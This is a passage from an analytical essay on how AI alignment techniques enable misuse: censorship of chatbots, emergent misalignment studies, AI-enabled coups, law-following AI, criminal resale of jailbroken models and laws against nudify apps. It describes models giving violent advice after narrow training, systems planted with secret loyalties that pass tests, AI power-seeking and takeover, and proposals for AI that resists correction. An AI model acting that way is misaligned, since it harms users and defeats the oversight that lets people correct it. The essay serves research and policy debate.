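| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of changing the model | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
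| Depth of the change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

Filtering is the most thorough of these methods, because a model cannot repeat information that was missing from its training data unless someone supplies it later. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 Financial Times report that Chinese AI companies remove "problematic" information from their training data and compile lists of forbidden keywords. Censorship can also affect models whose developers may never have intended it. Western models give somewhat censored answers to prompts in simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the text available in that script.

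For the second stage, Ball and Hackemann report that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", and a separate set of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse to answer. About half of the refusal prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A Western company might use the same kind of set to stop a model from explaining how to make a bomb.

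Financial Times journalists also saw a control at the third stage. A Chinese model called Yi-large wrote an answer critical of Xi Jinping, China's leader, and then replaced it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had checked the finished text. Private owners can use run-time controls too. Elon Musk promised to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's chatbot, and Grok's tone changed soon afterwards, apparently because of edits to its system prompt. One new instruction was to be more "politically incorrect", and Grok went on to praise Hitler, which suggests that even an owner with full access may not get quite the behaviour he wants.

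Suppressing a model's outputs is not always misuse, because every kind of alignment suppresses some outputs and societies disagree about which ones it should suppress. Ball and Hackemann call it misuse only when it violates internationally recognised human rights, or serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision. Training a model to refuse requests for criticism of a ruling party would meet this standard.

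It is less clear how much alignment research has added to censorship. Keyword lists are an old tool that needs no research on language models, and Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that a government can simply ban a chatbot, as China has done with Western ones. But a ban means giving up the chatbot's benefits. Preference training lets a government have a capable chatbot that doesn't discuss Tiananmen Square, which would be much harder with keywords alone. Alignment research has probably helped governments censor AI while losing less of its economic benefit, although nobody seems to have measured how much less.

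Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop. They point to reported suicides linked to badly aligned chatbots, and they expect that criminals and terrorists would find models much more useful without safeguards. They instead ask for measures such as standard tests for political censorship, disclosure of how companies train their models, and enough competition that users can switch models. These measures would help users in countries with a choice of chatbots, but not people whose government blocks the alternatives. Some critics go further and value jailbreaks because people under a repressive government can use them to get around its controls, though criminals can use the same jailbreaks.

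### What a reversal requires

A person who types requests into a chatbot cannot swap the labels it learned from. The researchers at OpenAI and the drug company could reverse their systems because they already controlled the code. An outsider would need the model's weights, or a company willing to train the model on data he supplies. Some companies offer this service, and according to *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), it can include reinforcement learning. The customer would then have some influence over what the model is rewarded for.

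Swapping labels could make a model willing to help with fraud, but it would not teach the model anything new about fraud. The drug company already had a good measure of what a poisoner would want, but most harmful goals are not the exact opposite of something developers already measure. For example, the opposite of accurate medical advice is wrong medical advice, which would not help a thief. He would want a model that is good at stealing, so he would use preference training in the ordinary way, with examples he had collected himself. He would then need some way to find out which of the model's attempts work.

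The same methods work for good and harmful goals, but the training data is harder to get for harmful ones. A company that wants a polite chatbot can hire annotators openly, buy data from specialist firms and collect feedback from millions of users. Criminals have to do most of this in secret. Their disadvantage shrinks when a model can generate and judge the examples, as in constitutional AI, though they would first need a model that does this for harmful goals.

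### When bad training spreads

Training a model to do one bad thing can also change how it behaves elsewhere. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer ordinary programming requests with code containing hidden security flaws. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that when people then asked the model about other subjects, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity. Nothing in the training data instructed it to do any of this. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

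Betley's team also trained a model on the same flawed code, presented as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the broad misalignment then largely disappeared, so the code alone cannot have been the cause. One explanation is that the model infers from its training data what kind of author to imitate. Someone who secretly gives people dangerous code is probably malicious in other ways too, whereas a teacher who uses it in a lesson is not.

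Experiments on models' internals support this explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal state that seem to represent a malicious character and that exist before any harmful training. Removing these directions throughout training reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had received no harmful training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that incorrect training data caused about as much broad misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests as in the ordinary version, so lost safety training is not the whole explanation.

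This could cause problems for someone building a harmful AI. A criminal who trains a model to plant security flaws in other people's software may also get dangerous advice from it. A fraudster needs his chatbot to stay charming for weeks, and a sudden remark about exterminating humanity would ruin the deception.

It is unclear how hard emergent misalignment is to avoid. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* finds that a model can learn the narrow bad behaviour on its own, but that the general version is more stable and more efficient, so ordinary training tends to produce it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several training schedules to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and did not find a convincing one. But the security-course experiment suggests that a criminal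 could easily avoid the problem by presenting his training data as lessons for professionals.

The effect may also be more fragile than it first appeared. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, produced it by training a model on risky financial advice. Training on about 40 examples of good advice then seemed to remove the misalignment, and it didn't return when they trained the model on the bad advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid improvement largely disappeared and the bad advice could misalign the model again. They also found that the training had little effect on how the model responded to requests that were themselves harmful. If that holds more widely, emergent misalignment makes a model treat ordinary users worse but doesn't make it much more useful to criminals.

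A builder also cannot easily predict which kind of misbehaviour will result. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on thirteen sets of training data and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. In earlier work they cite, models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice made directly harmful recommendations. Researchers still dispute the cause of this variation.

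At present, emergent misalignment probably makes purpose-built harmful AI somewhat less reliable, but a patient builder could test for it and try to work around it. Safety researchers are also trying to eliminate it, so that companies can let customers train models without unpleasant surprises. Several of their techniques already reduce how far the effects of narrow training spread to other behavior. If they learn to contain those effects, a criminal who wants a model that plants security flaws could use the same techniques to get one that does only that.

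## Whether AI that obeys its operators is easier to misuse

Criminals want a model that does what they ask and nothing else, and so do almost all honest users. What would happen if developers achieved that kind of obedience in a system far more capable than people?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that surpasses humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work. An AGI whose goals differ from those its designers intended may act against people, who may be unable to stop it. But if an AGI reliably does what some group wants, that group gains the same power over everyone else.

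### The two dangers

People usually fear misaligned AGI because power and resources help with almost any goal, so almost any system with a goal has a reason to seek them. Critics reply that extreme power may not be much more useful than moderate power, or that an AGI might act on a collection of habits rather than relentlessly pursue one goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that extreme power seems more useful for many open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, and that training could produce habits of seeking power. They accept that some misaligned systems may be less dangerous than others.

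The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that aligned AGI would be dangerous too. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report, he reasoned that complete alignment means serving the operators' wishes, including harmful ones. Operators with a near-monopoly on such a system could have far more power than any present technology gives anyone. Even if they used it well, they might change their minds or lose control of it to somebody worse. He also thought the danger from misaligned AGI would mostly pass once developers learned to align such systems, but the danger of misuse would last as long as aligned systems existed.

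### Yum's argument and a reply

*Language Agents and Malevolent Design* (Yum, 2024) makes a similar argument about language agents, which use a language model to plan their actions and keep their goals and plans in text that people can read. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) argued that this design makes AI safer. For example, researchers once trained an AI to open chests where keys were scarce, and it went on hoarding keys when there were plenty. A language agent told to open chests should understand that it needs keys only to open them.

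Yum accepts that language agents would be easier to align, and argues from there:

1. Language agents make it easier to align AI with human intentions.
2. They therefore also make it easier to align AI with harmful intentions.
3. This makes harmful AI more likely, and the harm probably outweighs the benefits.

He thinks the people who gain most are those who now lack the programming skill to build such systems. He adds that merely believing alignment is easy could be dangerous. A group that wants to make a biological weapon with AI might hold back for fear of errors. If it could read the system's plans, it might go ahead, even if the plans were less reliable than they looked. Easier alignment could therefore increase both the number of people willing to try and the share who are able to.

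Yum argues that the harm would outweigh the benefits because some harms are irreversible and criminals don't wait for regulators to approve their products. He compares the situation to a world where nuclear weapons were easy to make and a few malicious or careless people could have destroyed civilisation. He still thinks it would be rash to give up language agents altogether.

Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, agrees that easier alignment could increase misuse but doubts that it would do more harm than good. Yum weighs harms such as surveillance and cyberattacks against benefits such as better cancer detection, but most of these harms and benefits would probably come even if nobody solved alignment. The right comparison is with a world where AI advances at the same pace but nobody adopts an alignment strategy. Yum also leaves out a misalignment catastrophe, the main harm that alignment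 is meant to prevent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that without alignment research there is a 10% chance of a misalignment catastrophe and a 1% chance of an equally bad misuse catastrophe. Research that cut the misalignment risk to 3% but raised the misuse risk to 5% would lower the total from 11% to 8%. If it raised the misuse risk to 9% instead, the total would rise to 12%. Neither Yum nor Kirk-Giannini offers real estimates.

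Yum argues that misaligned systems often do little damage, and cites an AI that was supposed to write Christmas carols but produced nonsense. Some failures are worse, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database. Kirk-Giannini mainly objects that people who fear a misalignment catastrophe have in mind advanced agents that competently pursue unintended goals. Yum's conclusion therefore seems more plausible for weak systems than for the very capable ones in the dilemma.

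### Whose goals the system follows

Friederich's argument seems to make the danger of misuse part of the meaning of alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree. They point out that a system aligned only with a particular target gives no weight to anyone outside it. But the target could include every being whose interests matter morally. Nobody would then be left outside, so aligning an AGI does not by definition create a danger of misuse.

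Suppose a country uses one very capable AI system to run its police records, street cameras and bank payments. The president wants to identify the organisers of a peaceful protest and freeze their accounts.

- **Aligned to the president.** The system finds the organisers and freezes their accounts. Their objections count only if the president happens to care about them.
- **Aligned to its users.** Suppose these include officials, police officers and ordinary citizens. The organisers can ask the system to hide their messages, but the president can still ask for their names, and a violent police officer can ask where his former wife is. She may be a user too, but that doesn't protect her if the system simply carries out each user's requests.
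- **Aligned to everyone affected.** The organisers' interests count as well as the president's, so the system would probably refuse to freeze the accounts. It would also have to decide what to do when shopkeepers want the street cleared and protesters want to stay. Whoever chose the rule for settling such conflicts would have considerable power over all of them.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. A statically aligned system's goals match the target's current goals, while a dynamically aligned system's goals keep matching as the target's goals change. If the president took office intending to hold elections on time and later decided to cancel one, a dynamically aligned system would help, but a statically aligned one might refuse because it still has the president's earlier goals. The statically aligned system might also keep freezing accounts after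 the president decided to stop. Static alignment limits long-term misuse partly because the system can become misaligned as its operators change their minds.

Alignment also comes in degrees. A partly aligned AGI might not aim to take over but be too unreliable to carry out a dictator's plans, which would reduce both dangers. But a system might also be obedient enough to help with one catastrophic attack without being aligned enough to be safe when left to itself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore treat the conflict between the two dangers as a trade-off whose size depends on the methods developers use and who has access to them.

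### Users, designers and complex plans

They expect a trade-off in practice mainly because complicated misuse needs a controllable system. Setting up a dictatorship takes many steps over a long time, and an AGI that starts pursuing its own goals halfway through is of little use. They think catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard without any alignment, and in many cases perhaps practically impossible.

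Users can usually reach a model only through its ordinary interface, where they can try to get past its refusals. Training a model to be helpful and honest makes it a better source of dangerous information. Harmlessness training counters this, but users keep finding ways around it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model with no training in helpfulness would be much less dangerous to begin with. They expect such workarounds to matter far more in an AGI, which by definition could match a team of human weapons experts.

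A model's designers can misuse it more easily than its users can, because they can retrain it or alter its internal states. GPT-4 refused some requests even from its designers, but that protection depended on their wanting to keep it. A government could force them to remove it, and a thief who stole the model's weights could alter the model much as its designers can. Any of these people could change whose goals the model follows, so a model that started out aligned with everyone might not stay that way.

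This reasoning is plausible, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call it speculative and discuss only a few alignment methods. Some serious misuse also needs very little alignment. The drug company's software found poisons after a simple change to its scoring, without having to follow a long plan.

Stopping alignment research for safety's sake might also do little to keep obedient AI from people who would misuse it. Companies would still want alignment methods for commercial reasons, since today's leading chatbots are helpful only because of them (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, *Law-Following AI*, 2025).

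### AI-enabled coups

Misuse by insiders could be most serious when they already have political power. An aspiring dictator needs soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues call this reliance on imperfectly loyal people an important safeguard against tyranny. Replacing these people with AI agents that always obey would weaken that safeguard.

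*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. Leaders could replace human staff with systems loyal only to them. Developers could also give a system a secret loyalty, so that it passed an army's tests but later served the plotters, with whom it would be very well aligned.

Obedient AI could make smaller abuses easier too. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prisoner who will go blind without daily medicine. After he insults a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. In the United States, the prisoner could sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights. If an AI warden did the same, the prisoner couldn't sue it, because the relevant law applies only to persons. If the state were immune from lawsuits and the medical staff had been deceived,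 he might have nobody to sue.

One participant in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that an attempted coup would also make it easier for misaligned AI to take over. The plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them, and could not easily use people to keep those systems in check. Cautious plotters might hold back for this reason, but better alignment research could remove their doubts.

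A government could refuse to use AI agents in sensitive jobs. O'Keefe and colleagues don't rule this out, but they note that the government would give up faster and cheaper public services, and might feel forced to adopt the agents if its rivals did.

### AI that follows the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents be loyal to their operators only within the law. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would hurt their operator. A henchman might avoid small offences, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. But it would not fear prison and would have no selfish reason to betray its operator for a lighter sentence.

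They prefer the law to a company's moral values partly because people disagree about those values. In 2024 Google tried to make the people in its AI-generated pictures more diverse, and its Gemini model depicted German soldiers from 1943 as racially diverse. Critics took this as a sign that Google was imposing its employees' politics on users. People disagree about the law too, but legislatures and courts make it through public procedures.

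*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) describes the proposal's central innovation as placing legal duties directly on AI agents without giving them the full rights of legal persons. Current models can already read statutes and reason about them with some reliability, so developers would not have to translate every law into computer code. But developers might not be able to make an agent follow the law reliably, since current alignment methods often fail.

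O'Keefe and colleagues also expect healthy demand for agents without legal constraints, since they see every such constraint as "a tax on the principal's goals". They therefore want the law to require law-following agents where the stakes are high, particularly in government. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that before governments give an agent any power, they should check that it will obey the law even when someone tells it not to.

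A requirement that AI follow the law could stop a president who wants to break a law still in force. It would do less against a ruler who can rewrite the law, and little against a criminal who trains his own model. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that immoral acts can be legal and that the law sometimes requires them. The idea is still at an early stage. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarise their ideas without claiming they agreed.

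### Resisting misuse and accepting correction

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that an AGI more capable than any human would defeat most attempts to misuse it if it steadily pursued the goal of resisting misuse. But many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can change its goals after building it. Developers could then fix a mistake in the system's goals, and anyone who took control of it could also give it worse ones.

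Friederich thought that democracies should consider accepting some loss of control. He suggested that they might eventually build AGI that belongs to no operator and resists takeover by anyone, somewhat as universities and constitutional courts are supposed to resist political pressure. This resistance could prevent a dictator from using the system, but it could also stop the designers from correcting any serious mistake they had made about its values.

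*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* considers a superintelligence that protects democracy, and accepts that such a system would have to resist correction on that point. A small group would still control its training. The essay suggests laws that would make the training process public and require developers to steer the system towards valuing democracy, but concedes that it is not at all obvious how such laws would work or who would enforce them. The laws would have to be in place before developers became powerful enough to escape oversight.

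A narrower approach is to improve robustness, a system's ability to behave reliably in unfamiliar situations and when people try to trick it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this research may largely avoid the trade-off, because it stabilises a system's behaviour without making it easier to give it new goals. A more robust model could resist a user's tricks without becoming more obedient to that user.

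Robustness would not stop a designer who chose harmful goals from the start, and might even help them. A perfectly robust surveillance system would be harder for dissidents to deceive, and nobody could redirect it later. Robustness therefore helps most when the people who train a system are more trustworthy than the people who use it.

### Reducing both dangers through governance

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung put more hope in governance, because many measures could reduce both misuse and misalignment. Companies and countries that race to build AGI have reasons to neglect safety of every kind, so slowing the race should help with both. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also suggest making developers liable for harm, requiring assessments by outside experts before release, and getting companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers are.

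Some policies still involve a trade-off. More public money for current alignment methods could make AI takeover less likely but misuse more likely. Open-weight release lets independent researchers study a model and prevents a few companies from holding all the power, but it also gives the model to people who would misuse it.

Governance probably has more effect on misuse than on a sudden takeover by AI. Laws could do little to stop a sufficiently powerful AGI that had already escaped human control and aimed to seize power. Misuse also depends on who has access to AI, what they want and who monitors them, all of which institutions can change.

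Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend that safety tests consider misuse by a system's designers and by people who steal it, as well as by ordinary users, and that papers on alignment methods discuss how malicious people might use them. Such tests would work best if the testers were independent of both the developer and the government, because a ruler who planned to use the system against his opponents would have good reason to choose the testers himself.

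## Why people build harmful AI

Someone who wants to use AI for harm can train a system, adapt an open-weight model, or abuse a mainstream service that a company runs for the public. A rough payoff for each route helps to explain why different people choose differently:

*payoff = expected gain − cost − chance of being caught × penalty*

The gain is the value, in money, of whatever the person wants. The table compares a fraudster with a government that wants to read and sort its citizens' private messages. All the numbers are invented.

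| Who and how | Expected gain | Cost | Chance of being caught × penalty | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster trains a system | $150,000 | $200 million | 2% × $500,000 = $10,000 | −$199.86 million |
| Fraudster adapts an open-weight model | $120,000 | $15,000 | 2% × $500,000 = $10,000 | $95,000 |
| Fraudster abuses a mainstream service | $100,000 | $1,000 | 6% × $500,000 = $30,000 | $69,000 |
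| Government trains a system | $2 billion | $400 million | 0 | $1.6 billion |
| Government adapts an open-weight model | $1.2 billion | $20 million | 0 | $1.18 billion |
| Government abuses a foreign service | $500 million | $1 million | 50% × $200 million = $100 million | $399 million |

The fraudster could never steal enough to pay for a system of his own. If he knows how to adapt an open-weight model, that is his best option, because no company can watch what he does with it. If he had to pay somebody $60,000 to adapt it, his payoff would fall to $50,000, and he would do better to use a mainstream chatbot despite the risk.

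The government gains enough to cover the cost of training, and its own police won't arrest it. If it used a foreign chatbot, the company might notice, cut it off and tell the newspapers, which the table counts as being caught.

These training costs are for a leading language model. A system that only recognises faces costs far less, so quite small firms can afford to train one. Costs are also falling, so more small firms will be able to afford training.

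### Governments

Governments mainly want harmful AI for weapons, surveillance and censorship. Yampolskiy wrote in 2015 that militaries funded a majority of AI researchers, and thought this explained why most purposefully dangerous AI was military. He gave no figures, and the claim would be hard to defend now that private companies pay for the largest systems. But armies can benefit from basic research they don't fund by buying or adapting what companies make.

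A government may also build a weapon it would rather not have, because it fears that a rival will build one first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two hostile countries are deciding whether to build an autonomous weapon. If neither does, each scores 0. If both do, each scores −2, because of the expense and the risk of accidents. A country that builds alone scores 1 and leaves its rival with −5. Whatever the other country does, each is better off building (1 instead of 0, or −2 instead of −5). So both build, which leaves them worse off than if neither had.

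Research could change these scores in either direction. A more reliable weapon is more attractive to build, but a good way to check what the other side has built could make an agreement possible.

Fear of a rival can also start a project that continues after the fear has gone. The United States began work on the atomic bomb partly because it thought Germany might get one first. By late 1944 it was fairly clear that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

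Surveillance has a more everyday appeal. To find out who had attended a protest, a ruler once needed many informers, and face-recognition software can now replace many of them. The best evidence of how this kind of demand affects research comes from computer vision, the field that develops methods for interpreting images. In a 2025 paper in Nature, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues analysed more than 19,000 papers presented at a long-running computer-vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited those papers.

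The number of papers that contributed to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s, according to the press release in Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*. In a random sample of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans. Some covered people's bodies and faces, and others covered their homes, streets and offices. Research from the United States and China led to by far the most surveillance patents. Kalluri and her colleagues also found that papers often referred to people as "objects", which can hide what a method is useful for.

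LatestLY's *5-fold surge in research linked to surveillance-enabling patents, study finds* reports that Birhane concluded that surveillance is pervasive and normal in computer vision and rejected the common view that only a small part of the field is harmful. I think the numbers support a weaker conclusion.

A car that detects pedestrians also extracts data about humans, and many patents never become products. The conference itself also grew a great deal over those decades, so a rising count need not mean a rising share. Still, the same methods could have been used mostly for robotics, protein design or climate models, and the patents suggest that the people paying for applications were more interested in analyzing data about humans. A researcher who publishes a general method has little control over who pays to apply it.

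### Whether weapons and police systems belong here

People disagree about whether military and police systems count as intentionally harmful AI. Some include them because their builders intend to hurt people, as with a drone designed to kill enemy soldiers. Others exclude them because most people accept some harm in self-defence or to catch a murderer, and because a category that covers both an army resisting an invasion and a gang of blackmailers gives little guidance about what to prevent.

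Yampolskiy wrote that distinguishing a malevolent AI from a merely more effective weapon is an important problem for safety research.

Campaigners and legislators have sought narrower restrictions. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit weapons that select and fire on targets without human approval, which would not affect most other military AI. European Union rules restrict particular uses, so the same software can be legal or illegal depending on why the police use it. Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025) explains that police may not use cameras to identify people in public in real time, except in response to specific threats such as terrorist attacks.

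It is probably best to leave open which systems to call "intentionally harmful" and to specify which harms are being counted. Research that makes face recognition more accurate helps both police looking for a kidnapped child and a dictator looking for a protester, whatever the system is called.

### Companies

Some companies build harmful tools because customers will pay for them. Spyware firms such as Israel's NSO Group sell governments software that secretly takes over a phone, so a government that can't build its own can buy it. NSO says its customers use the software against criminals and terrorists, but investigators have also found it on the phones of journalists and activists. Spyware has so far depended more on undiscovered flaws in phones than on AI, but AI that finds such flaws could make spyware cheaper to produce.

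"Nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, depend entirely on AI. Their victims are overwhelmingly women and girls. The analysis company Graphika estimated that 24 million people visited such sites in September 2023 (reported in Murphy, 2023, *‘Nudify’ apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring*). The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 181 sites averaged more than 40 million unique visitors a month from December 2025 to March 2026 (cited in 444.hu, 2026, *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata*). The two counts may cover different sites, and the later one may count the same person once for each site they visit, so comparing them doesn't give a reliable growth rate.

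Traffic to the leading sites has been fairly steady. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) found that ten of them together had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, up 4% in six months. One of the best known, Clothoff, had 1.98 million visits to its main site that month, more than twice its earlier average.

Revenue is harder to measure. One service claims its affiliate scheme, which pays people for bringing in customers, has generated $2.6 million in profits. Graphika, in *Don't Look at This Photograph*, could not verify this claim.

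Users can also get such images from a mainstream service if its safeguards are weak. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made about 3 million sexualised images, not all of them nudes, in eleven days from 29 December 2025. The Independent's *What to know about UK legal changes* describes pictures of women and children in bikinis as well as nude and sexually explicit ones. After a public outcry, Grok's maker, xAI, announced measures to stop users from editing photos of real people in this way where it is illegal. Better safeguards on mainstream services presumably send some of these users to the nudify sites, but the sites are less convenient and often charge.

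### Criminals

Criminals who sell AI to other criminals mostly seem to resell somebody else's model. For *Malla* (2024), Lin, Liao and colleagues searched 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums and found 14 chatbot services advertised for crime. They also found 198 similar projects on Poe and FlowGPT, public platforms where people can set up their own chatbots. More than 90% of these services and projects could write malicious code, and about 40% could write phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money.

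Lin and colleagues obtained nine of the 14 services and tried to identify their underlying models. Two ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and two on older OpenAI models. Another pointed to a public version of Meta's Llama 2 that would answer anything. None of the models the researchers could trace had been built from scratch for crime, and some customers were paying for little more than a jailbreak prompt.

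The services cost up to $199 a month, compared with $399 for one conventional computer worm. The best-known service, WormGPT, received 84 cryptocurrency payments worth $28,325 in under two months of 2023. That is a decent income for a small seller, but less than a thousandth of what it costs to train a leading model. Some of the income may have come from fraud, since Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT and two other services but never got access to any of them, and other buyers complained of the same thing.

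These sellers also depend on the companies they borrow from. Three of the services stopped working when OpenAI retired its older models in January 2024. Sellers can avoid this by running an open-weight model themselves, and today's open-weight models are far better than those of 2023. Lin and colleagues' figures are therefore better evidence of why criminals borrow than of the market's current size.

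A skilled criminal has little reason to buy a crime chatbot. The security company Recorded Future suggests in *Emerging AI Threats* that the customers are people who don't know how to bypass a commercial model's safeguards. If so, these services mainly increase the number of people who can carry out attacks, and do less for those who already could.

Some offenders adapt models themselves because mainstream services refuse their requests. The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes people who train off-the-shelf image models on large collections of child abuse images, or on pictures of one child, and sell the results to other offenders at a significant profit. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material, found a web page linking to models depicting 128 named victims.

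AI may also attract criminals because it distances them from the crime. Yampolskiy expected people to build software that commits crimes while shielding its creator from legal responsibility, and he mentioned a program that had bought illegal content from hidden websites. A court might still hold the creator responsible, but only if the police found him.

### People who want mass death

The threat of prison does very little to deter someone who expects to die in his attack. The main obstacle for such people is the difficulty of killing on a large scale, so research that makes this easier could affect them more than any other group.

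There seems to be no good count of people whose goal is mass killing itself. Most people who kill for a cause want territory, publicity or political concessions. The best-known doomsday cult to attempt mass killing is probably Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with plenty of money and trained chemists. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo and is not known to have killed anyone, apparently because it used a harmless vaccine strain. In 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

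Aum was rich and determined but still made basic technical mistakes, which is partly reassuring. But it also means that the group's lack of skill was protecting people, and a capable AI adviser could weaken that protection. One sect is too little evidence to estimate how often similar groups will appear.

Counting terrorists could also miss people who already hold power. Some psychologists think that callous and manipulative people are overrepresented among political and business leaders, and several twentieth-century dictators killed millions. A dictator doesn't need technical skill, because he can order other people to build the system.

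### Laws against building harmful AI

Yampolskiy wrote that very little could be done to prevent malevolent AI until creating it on purpose was a crime. Creating a few kinds of harmful system is now a crime. In England and Wales, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* made it an offence from 29 June 2026 to make, adapt or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images, punishable by up to three years in prison. The offence covers a tool if a reasonable person would think it was for that use. Developers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to stop people using the tool without the consent of the person shown.

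The Act also makes it an offence to make, possess or supply an AI model adapted to produce child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. This part had not come into force by late August 2026. The government says it is aimed at offenders who adapt models and will not criminalise AI developers. Ministers can allow approved organisations to hold such models for testing, which should protect safety researchers.

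So far, authorities have acted more against users of harmful AI than against its builders. A separate British law made it a crime in February 2026 to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent. A detective quoted in UKNIP's *Kent Man Admits Using AI to Create Child Sex Images* said a Kent man who admitted using AI to make such images may be the first person convicted under that law.

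The European Union has banned several uses of AI since February 2025, including scraping photographs from the internet to build huge face-recognition databases. On 2 December 2026 it added nudify apps and systems that generate child abuse material. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reports that the ban also covers general systems that lack reasonable safety measures. The ban could therefore apply to an ordinary image generator as well as a specialist app. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. On the day the nudify ban took effect, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

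Minnesota was the first American state to ban nudification technology. The state House voted 132 to 1 for a bill that set a civil penalty of up to $500,000 and let victims seek damages, as CBS News' *Minnesota House passes bill banning "nudification technology"* reports. xAI is challenging the law in court. In September 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend it while the case continues, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

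These penalties should matter to a large company with a known address. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), expects the European ban to at least make big firms think harder about safeguards. Anonymous operators abroad have much less to fear. San Francisco's city attorney sued the nudify app Clothoff, among others, to try to shut it down. *Nudify app's plan to dominate deepfake porn hinges on Reddit, docs show* reports that a former employee told Der Spiegel that Clothoff's operators seemed unimpressed and had bought a network of other nudify apps.

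The payoff formula suggests why. Suppose a nudify site earns $1 million a year and costs $200,000 to run, and its owner would lose $5 million if caught. The penalty alone would cancel his $800,000 profit only if he had at least a 16% chance of being caught each year. If the real chance is 1%, the expected penalty is only $50,000 a year. But if his payment and hosting companies drop him, his income might fall to $200,000 and his costs double. He would then lose $250,000 a year, including the expected penalty, even with the chance of being caught still at 1%.

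Those companies have a good deal of influence. Lakatos examined 85 nudify sites in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* and found that Amazon and Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and that 53 let users sign in through Google. Indicator counted at least 9,156 ads for such tools on Facebook and Instagram in autumn 2025. If these companies dropped them, some sites would find other suppliers, but probably more expensive or less reliable ones.

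None of this does much to deter governments. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the British offences include legal defences for the intelligence agencies. A government that builds AI to attack its neighbours or watch its critics will usually face a penalty only if other countries, or its own courts and voters, can impose one.

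## How falling costs and open release widen access

The fraudster in the earlier payoff table could not train his own system because it would have cost $200 million. That price is falling, and he can also wait for someone else to release a finished model for free. Falling prices and free releases both increase the share of willing people who can obtain a suitable system, but at very different speeds.

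### Why the same performance gets cheaper

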